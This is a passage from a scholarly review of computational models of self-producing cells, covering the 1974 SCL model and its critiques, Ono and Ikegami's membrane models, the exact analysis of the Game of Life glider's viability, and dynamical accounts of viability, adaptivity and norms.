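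The cell passes the test only because the last step makes an exception for permanent, necessary components. Von Kamp rejects this exception and concludes, for two separate reasons, that the cell is not autopoietic.

One issue is the gaps in the boundary. The two ends of a broken chain do not interact, so a boundary that runs across the gap exists only for the person looking at the screen. Von Kamp points out that a caption in the 1974 paper describes new links as re-establishing the unity, which suggests that the break had ended it. Milan Zeleny, who built a similar program in the 1970s, instead treated the alternation of rupture and closure as a natural rhythm of living systems.

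Von Kamp's reading is very strict, as he concedes. It oddly implies that a cell loses its organisation, and so dies, each time its boundary breaks, and comes back to life at each repair. One could instead judge the boundary over a period longer than a typical repair, much as Montévil and Mossio judge an enzyme over the length of a whole reaction. A brief gap would then not count as the cell's death. However, somebody would have to decide how long a gap may last, which is hard to reconcile with Maturana and Varela's insistence that a system is either autopoietic or not.

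The catalyst is a more serious problem because it drives essentially the only productive reaction in the model, yet it comes from outside the network. Von Kamp considers leaving it out and treating the membrane alone as the self-producing unit, since the membrane lets substrate through. But this excludes the main production process from the system, and without a catalyst on one side, there is no way to tell which side of the membrane is the inside.

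Judged by Di Paolo and Thompson's enabling relations, the model has a further weakness, because link production does not depend on the membrane. The catalyst does not decay, and it makes links wherever there is substrate. If the membrane were removed, production would continue and the links would scatter. The membrane therefore helps to repair itself by trapping links, but it is not needed to make them. In a living cell, metabolism fails without the membrane.

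McMullin also suggested, tentatively, that a self-produced boundary should be able to keep apart two networks with the same organisation. By von Kamp's account, McMullin concluded that the SCL cells fail this test, because two that touch would tend to merge. A boundary that cannot separate a cell from its neighbour does little to make the cell an individual, though whether every living thing needs a membrane is disputed.

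### Cells that make their own catalyst

Von Kamp built a version of SCL that removes most of these faults. Its catalysts make more catalysts. Links can join a closed chain, so the membrane grows without opening, and a large cell can split in two. Links can also extend the lifetime of those already in the membrane, so the cell can maintain its membrane before it breaks. When substrate is scarce, a cell tends to swell without dividing and may eventually burst, sometimes damaging its neighbours. Von Kamp argues that these cells pass the test, but admits that some of the added processes resemble nothing in real chemistry.

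Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami, at the University of Tokyo, took a different approach in a series of papers that includes a 2000 article on an abstract cell. Their *Model of self-replicating cell capable of self-maintenance* uses a triangular grid with about a hundred particles at each site. There are five kinds of particle. A is a catalyst that turns the raw material X into more A and into the membrane particle M. A, M and X all decay into a waste product, Y, which an outside source of energy turns back into X. The fifth, W, represents water and does not react.

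Nothing in this model bonds to anything else. The membrane forms because M repels the other particles, roughly as oil and water separate. Whether a particle moves or reacts depends on the change in energy, ΔE, according to the rule

f(ΔE) / f(−ΔE) = e^(−ΔE),

where f sets the rate of the change. A step that raises the energy by 1 unit therefore has about 37% of the rate of the reverse step. When M repelled its surroundings equally in all directions, it gathered into spots. When Ono and Ikegami made the repulsion stronger in front of and behind each particle than at its sides, M lined up into thin films, and a film that surrounded a patch of A could hold it in.

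They then started a run with part of the membrane missing. The catalyst leaked out through the hole and became too dilute to keep reproducing, and without a supply of M, the rest of the membrane decayed. This is the kind of interference that Di Paolo and Thompson's definition requires. Removing the membrane stops the catalyst from reproducing, and losing the catalyst stops the upkeep of the membrane, so each depends on the other, which is not the case in the 1974 cell.

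The same rules also produce growth and division. When M repels X and Y only weakly, X flows into the cell, where the catalyst is using it up, and the cell grows. Past a certain size, the cell starts to form new membrane inside itself. In one run, this membrane divided the cell into five daughters, which grew and divided in turn, though some cells died from a shortage of material or interference from other cells. Stronger repulsion between membrane particles that point in different directions made the membranes stiffer and the cells more regular.

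In *Selection of Catalysts through Cellular Reproduction*, a later paper by Ono and Ikegami, cells appeared without a starting cell. The particles began in random positions on a grid of 64 by 64 sites. Scraps of membrane formed and began to hold the catalysts in place. Wherever catalysts were slightly denser, they used up more raw material, so more diffused in from the surrounding areas, leaving too little for the catalysts there. This produced active regions inside membranes and dead regions outside.

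This version had ten kinds of catalyst, which copied themselves equally fast but differed in how well they made membrane. The worst made none. At the start it accounted for 40% of the catalysts, and the three best were absent. After 600,000 steps the worst had fallen to 7% and the three best together had reached about 41%. Mutation alone would have brought each kind to around 10%, and the three best together to around 30%. Ono and Ikegami attribute the difference to selection among cells, since a cell that maintains its membrane survives to pass on its mixture of catalysts. The explanation is plausible, but these figures come from a single run, and the three best ended only modestly above the share expected from mutation alone.

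### Later models and the choice of rules

In his 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin judged the computer models fruitful but said it remained unclear how fine-grained and coarse-grained models relate to each other or to laboratory work on artificial life. For example, SCL has one particle to a square, so a membrane is either whole or broken, whereas Ono and Ikegami's model has a hundred to a site, so a membrane is a matter of concentration and can thin gradually before it fails. The two kinds of model could therefore differ in when a cell dies, even if they represented the same chemistry.

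Several later models added movement. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes how Suzuki and Ikegami changed the behaviour of the membrane links in the 1974 design so that the cell crept like an amoeba and climbed chemical gradients. Egbert and Di Paolo used another cell-like model to study how far such movement depends on the cell maintaining itself. Others, including Agmon and colleagues, modelled the chemistry as continuous concentrations and mapped which disturbances a protocell survives. Battle has rebuilt the original idea using simulated physical bodies connected by joints, with reaction rules designed to conserve mass.

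In all these models, the modeller chooses the rules and then checks whether a cell appears. Ono and Ikegami acknowledge that their repulsion values were arbitrary, but report that membranes form over a wide range of values. This partly answers the suspicion that the values were tuned to produce cells. A map of how much of that range also produces cells that last and divide would strengthen the answer.

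Gaul's undergraduate thesis at Indiana University, *Biological Organisation and Viability* (2025), extends Beer's analysis of the glider to cellular automata with larger neighbourhoods and to continuous space. It also introduces a way to derive an automaton's rules from the organisation of an individual, which could in principle show how special the rules have to be for that individual to exist. But the individuals are patterns of on and off states, much simpler than Ono and Ikegami's cells, and nobody has yet derived rules this way for a model with a catalyst and a membrane.

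### Self-production or a picture of it

Even a model with well-justified rules might only depict a self-producing cell. Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life research, hoped for models so lifelike that they would be examples of life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, presents Steen Rasmussen's argument that life in a computer is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria for telling the living from the nonliving.

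The conclusion follows only if simulating a process is a way of carrying it out. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee denied this, arguing that a simulation only represents its object, however detailed it becomes. In the 1974 model, the program reads numbers that represent a catalyst and two substrates, then writes numbers that represent a link, but no catalyst acts on a substrate. The same processor does this for every particle, and the memory that holds the link exists before the link forms and after it disappears.

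A defender can reply that numbers in a computer's memory are also physical states, and that they depend on one another. If someone deletes the catalyst, links stop appearing. The simulated cell relies on a processor it did not make, but a bacterium did not make the laws of chemistry either. This reply is good on organisation but less convincing on production, because a bacterium's enzymes make new molecules, whereas the simulated catalyst only affects what the processor writes.

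Maturana and Varela's position allows a simulated cell to be autopoietic without being alive. Their definition refers to the space in which the components exist but does not require that space to be physical. They held, however, that only autopoiesis in physical space makes something alive, and Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, applied the same condition to computer programs. Von Kamp accordingly counts some simulated cells as autopoietic but none as living, since their particles are particles only to a human observer. This is consistent, provided that rewriting a number can count as production. On this view, the simulations can provide what Varela called validation by construction without being alive.

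Under any of these views, a programmed rate of decay is not the same as the precariousness of a living cell. Bich and Arnellos likewise treat intrinsic instability as essential to autopoiesis. The six-step test, however, does not mention decay, so von Kamp counts a set of simulated micelles as autopoietic even though their molecules never break down and they have nothing to repair. These micelles are tiny droplets whose surfaces help make more of their own molecules.

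## An exact case: the glider in the Game of Life

The simulated cells in these models can all die, but nobody has worked out the full set of conditions that would kill one. In most computer models of cells, the modeller decides beforehand what counts as death, so the question doesn't arise. In *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) describe a simulated colony of the bacterium *E. coli* in which an antibiotic damages the cell walls, and a bacterium dies when the hole in its wall passes a critical size. They call this kind of limit extrinsic. An intrinsic limit, which actual organisms have, follows from the system's own organisation and marks the point where that organisation can no longer continue. An extrinsic limit may closely imitate an intrinsic one, but it cannot explain why the organism dies at that point, because the modeller put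 it there.

In 2024 Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived an intrinsic viability limit for the glider, a small moving pattern in the Game of Life, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. As far as they know, this was the first such derivation for an individual that emerges from simpler parts. Beer had proposed the glider as a model of autopoiesis in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The glider resembles a cell much less than Ono and Ikegami's model does, but it is simple enough for exact calculation.

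### The rules and the pattern

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of its grid is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the squares update at once at each step.

- An off square turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.
- An on square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on.
- Every other square is off at the next step.

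A glider has five squares that are on. In an otherwise empty grid, it returns to its original shape after four steps, having moved one square diagonally.

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

The glider alternates between two forms, which Beer calls the wedge (at the start and at step 2) and the rocket (at steps 1 and 3). Each form can face in four directions and has a mirror image, which makes sixteen configurations.

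The off squares matter as much as the on squares, because an extra on square beside the glider would change the neighbour counts. Beer therefore counts the 17 off squares that touch an on square as part of the glider. They form its boundary and bring its total to 22 squares.

Operational closure requires only that the processes in a glider depend on one another in a loop, which one can check directly. *Emergence Explained* calls gliders epiphenomenal, a by-product of rules that only turn single squares on and off, because gliders do not appear in those rules. This describes the rules fairly, but bacteria do not appear in the laws of chemistry either.

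### From single squares to a closed network

Beer treats each update of a square as a process, much like a chemical reaction. The reactants are the current states of the square and its eight neighbours, and the product is the square's next state. Production turns a square on, destruction turns it off, and maintenance keeps it as it is. In the first step of the table, production turns on two of the glider's 22 squares, destruction turns off two, and maintenance keeps three on and fifteen off.

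One process enables another when its product is among the other's reactants. For a glider in an empty grid, tracing these links from step to step gives a closed network. In other surroundings, the products of processes at the glider's edge also depend on reactants outside it. For example, the leftmost square in the second row of the table is off at the start. Three of its neighbours inside the glider are on, and one neighbour, above it and to the left, is outside the glider. The square turns on if that outside neighbour is off, since the count is then three, but stays off if the neighbour is on, which makes the count four. Beer calls this a partial process because part of what determines it is unknown until the glider's surroundings are specified.

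Beer and colleagues put partial processes at the glider's edge and followed every outcome in which a glider remained. The resulting network has 352 processes, 22 for each of the sixteen configurations, and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes have incoming links but no outgoing ones, so they lie outside the closure, like process D in the earlier five-process example. They correspond to squares that the glider sheds as it moves, which Beer and colleagues compare to waste.

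### Which disturbances a glider survives

The network records which process enables which, but not where anything is. Beer and colleagues recovered the positions by treating the network as a jigsaw puzzle. Each process describes a block of nine squares, and the processes it enables must fit around its product without contradicting one another. Their algorithm joined pieces that shared processes until no more would fit. This produced sixteen arrangements, one for each configuration of the glider.

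They then replaced all the links between any two configurations with a single arrow. The sixteen configurations and their arrows show every way a glider can change and still be a glider. The arrows fall into six classes, which Beer named with arbitrary colours. Each class contains all the surroundings that cause the same change, allowing for rotation and reflection.

The next table lists the classes. Its last column gives the number of patterns in the 24 squares immediately around the glider that produce each change when all squares further away are off.

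| Class | Change of form | Direction of travel | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge to rocket | Unchanged | 8,320 |
| Grey | Rocket to wedge | Unchanged | 15,456 |
| Blue | Wedge to wedge | Unchanged | 21,112 |
| Brown | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 8,192 |
| Orange | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 34,816 |
| Green | Rocket to rocket | Turned by a right angle | 7,040 |

The black and grey classes, which include empty surroundings, leave the glider's normal cycle unchanged. The other classes alter its course. In the following example from the brown class, four extra "on" squares surround the wedge from the first table.

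| Wedge with four extra on squares | One step later |
|---|---|
| ■□■□□■ | □□□□□□ |
| □□□■□□ | □□□■□□ |
| □■■■□■ | □□■■□□ |
| □□□□□■ | □□■□■□ |

The four extra squares change this glider, which would have moved down and to the right, into a rocket that moves up and to the left. The extra squares have all switched off, so the glider continues in its new direction through an otherwise empty grid.

The effect of a disturbance depends partly on the glider's form. Every pattern in the blue class changes a wedge into a different wedge but destroys a rocket. Maturana and Varela used "perturbation" to mean a disturbance whose effect depends on the system in this way. Wedges survive 72,440 of the 16,777,216 possible patterns in the 24 squares, while rockets survive 22,496.

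The sixteen configurations and six classes make up the glider's cognitive domain, the full set of interactions it can undergo without losing its organisation. Whether this domain should be called "cognitive" is a separate dispute, but we can say exactly how coarse the glider's responses are. Two patterns of the same class leave a given glider in the same configuration, so they can't be told apart from the glider's state afterwards.

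Beer had already mapped this domain in 2014 by testing every pattern in the 24 squares. The diagram derived from the network matches that map, which is a good check on the derivation because Beer's test did not use the network.

### The edge of the viability region

Beer and colleagues had to include squares further out to find where the glider's viability region ends. A glider moves into squares that were previously outside it, and the next states of those squares depend partly on squares further away. The calculation therefore covers the glider's 22 squares, the 24 immediately around it and the 32 around those, 78 in all. These squares have 2⁷⁸ possible arrangements, about 3 × 10²³, of which only about one in two million has a glider at the centre.

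Among the arrangements with a central glider, 183,360,743,800,832 still contain one after the next step and 143,876,619,822,432,256 do not. About 0.13% of these arrangements, or roughly one in 786, preserve the glider.

This figure counts every arrangement of the surrounding squares equally, so it isn't the chance that a glider will survive in a typical game. In most arrangements about half of those squares are on, and the Game of Life rarely stays so crowded. In Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, grids that began with 15% to 60% of their squares on settled at about 2.9%. If each of the 56 surrounding squares had that chance of being on, independently of the others, all of them would be off about 19% of the time. A glider with nothing around it always survives the next step, so a glider's chance of surviving that step would be at least 19%, well over a hundred times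 the original figure.

Gliders nevertheless rarely survive in crowded grids. Beer filled grids of 100 by 100 squares at random and counted the gliders. If each square is on with probability *p*, the expected number of gliders per square is 16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷, because there are sixteen configurations and each needs five on squares and seventeen off squares. This is greatest when *p* is 5/22, which gives about one glider per grid. Almost all of these gliders are destroyed at the first step. Other patterns soon turn into gliders, though, and for most starting densities the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps and then slowly falls towards zero. New gliders need surroundings with a moderate number of on squares to form but sparse surroundings to last, so gliders persist indefinitely only within two narrow ranges of starting density.

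The glider's fragility is typical of patterns in this automaton. *Resilient Life* (2020) describes tests of many self-maintaining patterns against various disturbances. Few were resilient, although certain structural features improved resilience.

### Squares that the glider cannot sense

A square can affect only itself and its immediate neighbours at the next step, so a glider's response can depend on the 24 squares next to it but not on the 32 beyond them. Beer and colleagues say that the glider cannot sense the outer squares, even though those squares help determine whether it survives.

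For example, suppose a row of three on squares lies directly beneath a wedge like the one in the tables, with two empty rows between them. At the next step, all 22 squares of the wedge change as they would in an empty grid, and the five on squares of a rocket appear. The row of three has become a column of three, and its top square touches the rocket. That square is part of the rocket's boundary, which must be off, so the glider's organisation is already broken. One step later the two patterns have merged and no glider remains.

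The outer squares make a considerable difference. When they are all off, about 0.28% of the patterns in the inner 24 squares preserve a glider, averaged over the two forms. Across all possible states of the outer squares, the share falls to the 0.13% given above.

The squares that matter to the glider's survival change from one transition to the next, and some of them lie outside it. This complicates the usual practice of fixing in advance a list of what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within bounds for an organism to survive. An account in which organisms regulate themselves by their distance from the edge of viability therefore cannot assume that they detect the edge itself. They may need to detect only something correlated with it, a possibility that dynamical models can test.

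The derivation also supports a more general claim, that a limit on survival can follow from an organisation without an extra rule about what is fatal. It would slightly overstate the result to say that the limit follows from closure alone, because each process in the closed network includes a piece of the automaton's rule, which is the physics of its world. Somebody also had to recognise gliders before drawing their network. Gaul makes the same point in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* about another pattern, which an observer can pick out in an arbitrary grid only after learning that it recurs. Given the rule and a recognised glider, the modeller can adjust only how strictly to define survival.

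### Whole lives

Of the 72,440 patterns that a wedge survives for one step, only 4,458 allow it to survive a second when the grid further away starts out empty, and only 2,241 allow it to survive past the tenth. The glider's surroundings follow the same rule as the glider and respond to it, so it does not meet a new, independent disturbance at each step.

This is structural coupling, which Maturana and Varela described only in words. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2020) worked it out exactly for small grids. He drew one diagram of how the glider responds to each state of its environment and another of how the environment responds to the glider. Each diagram limits the paths available in the other, and Beer used these constraints to derive every life a glider could live in such a grid. He then located those lives within the complete map of how the grid's states follow one another.

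The result gives structural coupling a precise meaning. For a given small grid, one can determine which histories are possible without relying on an observer's impression that the glider suits its surroundings. But the method will not extend far by brute force, because each additional square doubles the number of arrangements. The 56 squares around a glider already have about 7 × 10¹⁶.

If two gliders in an otherwise empty grid come close enough to overlap, either at least one of them is destroyed or both continue as if the other were absent. To change a glider's course without destroying it, squares must be on in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one. Gliders can therefore redirect each other only when other squares nearby are also on.

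### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

Because a pattern with sixteen configurations might be too simple to generalise from, Gaul applied the same analysis to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which a square's neighbourhood can be any size. The rules set one range of densities at which an off square turns on and another at which an on square stays on. Conway's game is the member whose neighbourhood is three squares wide.

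In one of the other rules, the neighbourhood is a block of 121 squares, including the central square. An off square turns on if 34 to 45 of them are on, and an on square stays on if 33 to 57 are. A solid six-by-six block of on squares persists under this rule. Each of its squares has all 36 on squares in view and stays on, while an off square next to the middle of one side has only 30 in view and stays off. Extra on squares nearby disrupt the boundary more easily than the interior. Four more in view of that off square would turn it on, whereas each of the block's own squares would stay on with up to 21 more in view.

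Densities are useful here because the number of surroundings soon becomes too large to list. They also apply in RealLife, a version in which space is continuous but time still advances in steps. The square block still exists there. When its sides are half as long as those of the neighbourhood, it fills a quarter of the neighbourhood of every point inside it. It persists if a quarter is dense enough for points to stay on but not dense enough for new ones to turn on.

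Moving patterns are harder. When Gaul wrote the 2024 paper, nobody had proved that any existed in RealLife, and it was unclear what should replace a network of separate processes when every point in space has its own process. In the later thesis, Gaul represented the network of a block as a graphon, a mathematical object that describes the limit of ever larger networks, and presented evidence that the networks of ordinary blocks approach this limit as their neighbourhoods grow. He also derived classes of survivable disturbance and viability limits for blocks, for patterns that alternate between two shapes, and for moving patterns that resemble gliders, so the method does not depend on the details of Conway's rule. It does not yet cover systems in which time is also continuous, such as the chemical reactions of a cell or Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life.

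### Fragility, energy and the observer

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. In their view, each kind depends on which aspects of a system are part of its definition and which emerge and can therefore fall apart without upkeep.

Systemic fragility belongs to the individual as a whole. A glider has it because it is a pattern in a grid, and the pattern can break up while the squares remain. A simulated bacterium defined as a single object cannot break up, and it dies only when a line of code removes it. An intrinsic limit requires systemic fragility, so the glider can have one but most models of cells cannot.

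It is less clear that the glider's processes are precarious in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense, meaning that they would stop without the network. Most of them keep an off square off, and in an empty grid the same squares would stay off without the glider, so under this description they are not precarious. But Beer's network identifies a process by the exact states of its nine squares, and most of those combinations do disappear with the glider. Whether the processes are precarious, like whether the network is closed, thus depends on how finely one describes them.

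Thermodynamic fragility concerns energy and matter, where the glider is least like an organism because it has no metabolism. In an empty grid, it travels forever without using anything up. Beer took a first step towards a more demanding world by holding chosen squares on or off from outside. A pattern that would collapse under the ordinary rules then persisted for as long as one square was held on, and an ordinary block followed a held square across the grid. These patterns depend on the held squares but draw no fuel from them that could run out. The glider's limits therefore concern shape and position, and they cannot represent starvation, which much of a real cell's machinery works to prevent.

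The result also depends partly on how the observer defines death. Beer and colleagues count a glider as dead if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a single step. One could instead allow it time to recover, as some patterns do. Gaul describes a block that returns to its normal shape one step after two extra squares are on in its boundary, and notes that the choice of recovery time is partly arbitrary. A more lenient rule would enlarge the set of surroundings that a glider survives and move the edge of its viability region. The simulated cell of 1974 raised the same problem when its membrane opened and closed again. For the glider, at least, one can calculate exactly what each choice would change.

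## Dynamical models of viability and adaptive regulation

Unlike the glider, a living cell can starve. Most dangers to it build up gradually, as one substance runs short or another accumulates, and modellers describe them with quantities that change continuously. This approach goes back to Ashby. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) traces his idea to the physiologists Claude Bernard, who wrote about the body's internal environment, and Walter Cannon, who coined the term homeostasis for the processes that keep most of the body's states steady. Ashby reworked their ideas into his essential variables, such as an animal's temperature and reserves of water and food.

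Each essential variable can serve as one axis of a graph. With two variables, the limits on them form a closed shape called the viability region, and each point inside it represents a state in which the animal is alive. The region does not show whether an animal in a given state will stay inside or is already on course to leave.

### Alive but doomed

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, worked out how to answer that question for models of ordinary differential equations, which give the rate of change of every variable in every state. They count an organism as dead when its state is on the edge of the viability region and moving outwards, so an organism whose state touches the edge and turns back has survived. When an organism dies, its equations stop applying, so the model removes its variables and continues with the rest.

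On this account, death is instantaneous, but dying takes time and happens inside the viability region. From some states in the region, an organism settles into a condition it can maintain indefinitely. From others, it is still alive but will reach the edge unless something outside the model intervenes.

A single equation is enough for an example. A cell contains a catalyst at concentration *x*, which helps to make more of itself from a supply of food and also breaks down:

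d*x*/d*t* = *s*·*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − 0.4*x*

The first term is production, where *s* is the supply. Production accelerates while the catalyst is scarce and levels off when it is plentiful. The second term is decay. The cell is alive as long as *x* is at least 0.2.

With *s* = 1, production and decay balance at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 2. Between these values, production is faster and *x* rises to 2. Above 2, decay is faster and *x* falls to 2. Below 0.5, decay is faster and *x* falls until it reaches 0.2, where the cell dies. A cell at 0.4 dies in about six time units, even though it has twice the minimum amount of catalyst and a full supply of food.

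If the supply drops to 0.7, no state is safe. The fraction *x*/(1 + *x*²) is never more than a half, so production can keep up with decay only if *s* is at least 0.8. A cell that starts at 2 takes about 20 time units to fall to 0.5 and about 5 more to fall to 0.2. If the supply returns to 1 during the first 20 units, the cell recovers. During the last 5 units the cell is still alive, but returning the supply to 1 no longer saves it.

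### Boundaries between fates

With one variable, the only boundary the modeller needs is an unstable balance point such as 0.5. With two or more variables, the standard method is to find the stable states and work out which starting points lead to each. McShaffrey and Beer point out that this method can fail for anything mortal, because an organism may die before reaching a state in which it could have lived. They therefore add three kinds of boundary, which they call manifolds.

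- **Mortality manifolds** separate organisms that just miss the edge of the viability region from organisms that hit it. To find one, the modeller looks for a point on the edge where the state moves exactly along the edge and then survives, and traces its path backwards in time.
- **Ordering manifolds** separate different causes of death. The modeller starts at a corner where two limits meet and the organism would break both at once, and again works backwards.
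- **Collapse manifolds** matter when several organisms interact. One death changes the conditions for the rest, so whether a survivor lives depends on the state it is in at that moment. A collapse manifold extends the boundary between the survivor's fates back into the period before the death.

Their first model is a cell with two molecules, each of which speeds up the production of the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two add up to more than 20. It has a stable state with concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, a total of 18.5. A cell that starts with 10 of the first molecule and 9 of the second has plenty of both and is heading for the stable state. But the first molecule increases faster than the second decreases, so after about four time units the total passes 20 and the cell bursts. The standard method would class this cell as safe, while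 the mortality manifold correctly places it among the cells that die.

In the second model, a cell with the same chemistry can move between two sources of food. It always moves toward the food that produces the molecule it has less of. Simulations of cells with little of either molecule showed thin alternating bands, where cells in one band died from a shortage of one molecule and cells in the next died from a shortage of the other. Calculating the ordering manifold showed that these bands are slices through two regions that twist around each other. It also revealed two small regions where the cell is bound to die, which simulations from nine million starting states had missed.

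The third model has two cells that affect each other through their waste products. On its own, the first cell has no stable state within its limits and either runs short of its molecule or makes so much that it bursts. The second cell slows the first cell's production, and together they can settle at levels where both survive. The first cell's homeostasis therefore depends on its neighbour, and a map of the first cell alone would show every starting state as doomed except the single unstable balance point.

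These models are small enough to draw, but larger ones will be harder to analyse because each added organism doubles the number of combinations of living and dead that the modeller has to consider. Random fluctuations add a further difficulty, since given enough time they can carry an organism across its viability boundary from any state. McShaffrey and Beer report that under mild noise a mortality manifold becomes a fuzzy band across which expected lifespan changes steeply, so the distinction between persisting and doomed becomes one between long and short expected lifespans.

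### Di Paolo's argument for adaptivity

An observer can draw such a map even for a system that does nothing to preserve itself. In his 2005 article *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Ezequiel Di Paolo asked what an organism must do for the difference between a safe course and a dangerous one to matter in its own operation. He was responding to Andreas Weber and Varela's proposal that self-production already gives an organism a purpose.

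Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis has no degrees and so provides only an all-or-nothing norm. Everything that happens before the organisation breaks down conserves it equally well. An animal that falls off a cliff conserves its autopoiesis until the impact, so if conservation is the only standard, nothing goes wrong during the fall. But organisms seem to treat some conditions as better or worse than others while they are alive, which requires a standard that comes in degrees.

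Robustness is the ability to survive a range of perturbations. A thick-walled cell may be robust without responding differently to the dangerous ones. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, which he defined as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When its state is "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability", an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts on the difference. The dangerous tendencies then weaken or reverse, which prevents the state from reaching the boundary with an outward velocity.

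In the catalyst example, suppose that the supply is 1 and an accident reduces *x* from 2 to 0.8. The concentration climbs back to 2 through the ordinary balance of production and decay, which is robustness. Now suppose that the supply falls to 0.7, and that the cell has extra membrane channels that open when *x* falls below 1 and bring the supply back to 1. When the channels open, *x* stops falling at a rate of 0.05 and starts rising at a rate of 0.1. The cell has changed its course from towards death to away from it, under an external supply that would have killed a cell without the channels.

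The example also exposes a weakness in the definition. Barandiaran and Egbert call it perhaps the most complete definition available, but they ask how close is "sufficiently close". If the channels opened only at 0.4, *x* would fall more slowly, at a rate of 0.022 instead of 0.063, but it would still reach 0.2. The cell has to act before *x* reaches 0.5, the edge of the doomed states, which lies well inside the viability region. That edge depends on what the cell can do, and if its channels could raise the supply above 2.08, it could recover from any living state. Closeness to death is therefore the wrong measure, and a better one is whether the organism responds while its response can still work.

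A defender of the original theory could reply that adaptivity adds nothing new, because writing the channels into the equations just produces another dynamical system, one that survives from a larger set of states. This is correct if we look only at which states lead to survival and which to death, since that alone cannot distinguish an adaptive cell from a robust one. The two differ in how they survive, which the modeller can discover only by interfering with the cell's parts.

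### Regulation with and without a regulator

In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) argue that a self-maintaining metabolism is not enough for adaptivity. They hold that the system also needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates, so that it can switch between alternatives as conditions change. The membrane channels meet this requirement, because an experimenter could jam them shut and production and decay would continue as before. The cell's recovery from 0.8 does not meet it, because that recovery consists of production and decay and so can't be switched off separately from them.

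Agmon and colleagues reached a different view using a model with no built-in regulator. In *Ontogeny and adaptivity in a model protocell* (2015) and a longer study the following year, they simulated chemical concentrations spread over a surface, where a patch of metabolism and its surrounding boundary produce each other. They perturbed this protocell repeatedly, recorded the shape it took after each perturbation, and linked the shapes into a network of possible life histories. The protocell sometimes returned to its earlier shape, sometimes took on a new one that also lasted, and sometimes fell apart.

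They measured the viability of each shape by its expected lifespan. A change of shape is locally adaptive if it lengthens the protocell's expected lifespan, and global adaptivity is a tendency for viability to increase over a longer history. They examined a simple adaptive change closely and found that it depended on processes spread across the protocell, with no explicit regulatory mechanism and no part that measured how far the protocell was from disintegrating.

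This is good evidence that a system can move away from danger without sensing its limits. It is weaker evidence about adaptivity as Di Paolo defined it, because his definition concerns how a longer expected lifespan comes about. A boulder that rolls into a sheltered hollow will also last longer, but it has not distinguished one tendency from another. Unlike the boulder, a protocell changes through its own chemistry, but the lifespan figures don't capture that difference. To decide whether the protocell is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, one would have to find out whether it responds differently to perturbations that shorten its life and those that do not, and whether this difference in response is what protects it.

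Barandiaran and Moreno would presumably still not call this regulation, since the protocell has no subsystem to do the regulating. Di Paolo's definition requires the system to distinguish tendencies but does not say that a separate part must do it, so it leaves the question open. A separate part makes regulation much easier to identify and lets a system keep several responses available. But requiring one for any regulation seems too strict, if only because the first regulators must have developed from chemistry that had none.

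### Establishing and following norms

For Barandiaran and Egbert, a norm is a standard by which a system's behaviour can succeed or fail. They distinguish establishing a norm from following one, and complain that earlier models treated the two separately. Some modellers specified a viability region themselves and studied how an agent could stay inside it. Others let the limits emerge from a model metabolism but gave it no behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted a single system that both establishes norms and follows them.

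Their metabolism has one catalyst, A, and one food, F. Two units of A and one of F turn into three units of A, the reverse reaction also occurs, and A decays into waste:

d[A]/d*t* = [F][A]²/2 − 0.075[A]³ − [A]

If the food concentration stays at 1.4, the catalyst concentration has a stable level of 7.57 and an unstable one of 1.76, below which it falls towards zero. If the food concentration stays below about 1.1, the catalyst concentration falls towards zero from any level. These thresholds follow from the rates of the three reactions and were not set separately. This is what Barandiaran and Egbert mean when they say that the metabolism establishes its own norm.

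They divide the possible states into regions, which the catalyst example can also illustrate. Their "living region" is the viability region. They call a state "precarious" if it is heading for death but can still be saved, whereas Di Paolo and Thompson use the word for processes that would stop without the network they belong to.

| Region | What will happen | The catalyst cell, if supply can never exceed 1 |
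|---|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if conditions stay as they are | *x* above 0.5 with *s* = 1 |
| Precarious | It dies if conditions stay as they are, but a change can save it | *x* above 0.5 with *s* = 0.7 |
| Terminal | It dies however conditions change | *x* from 0.2 to just under 0.5 |
| Dead | The system no longer exists | *x* below 0.2 |

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would return the system to the viable region in time. They call the set of these values the normative field. A simpler version for the catalyst cell lets the supply jump at once. From a supply of 0.7, a cell at 1 or above needs an increase of 0.1, a cell at 0.6 needs slightly more than 0.2, and a cell just above 0.5 needs almost 0.3. A cell in a worse position needs a larger correction, so the norm has degrees, which gives a quantitative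 answer to Di Paolo's complaint about all-or-nothing norms.

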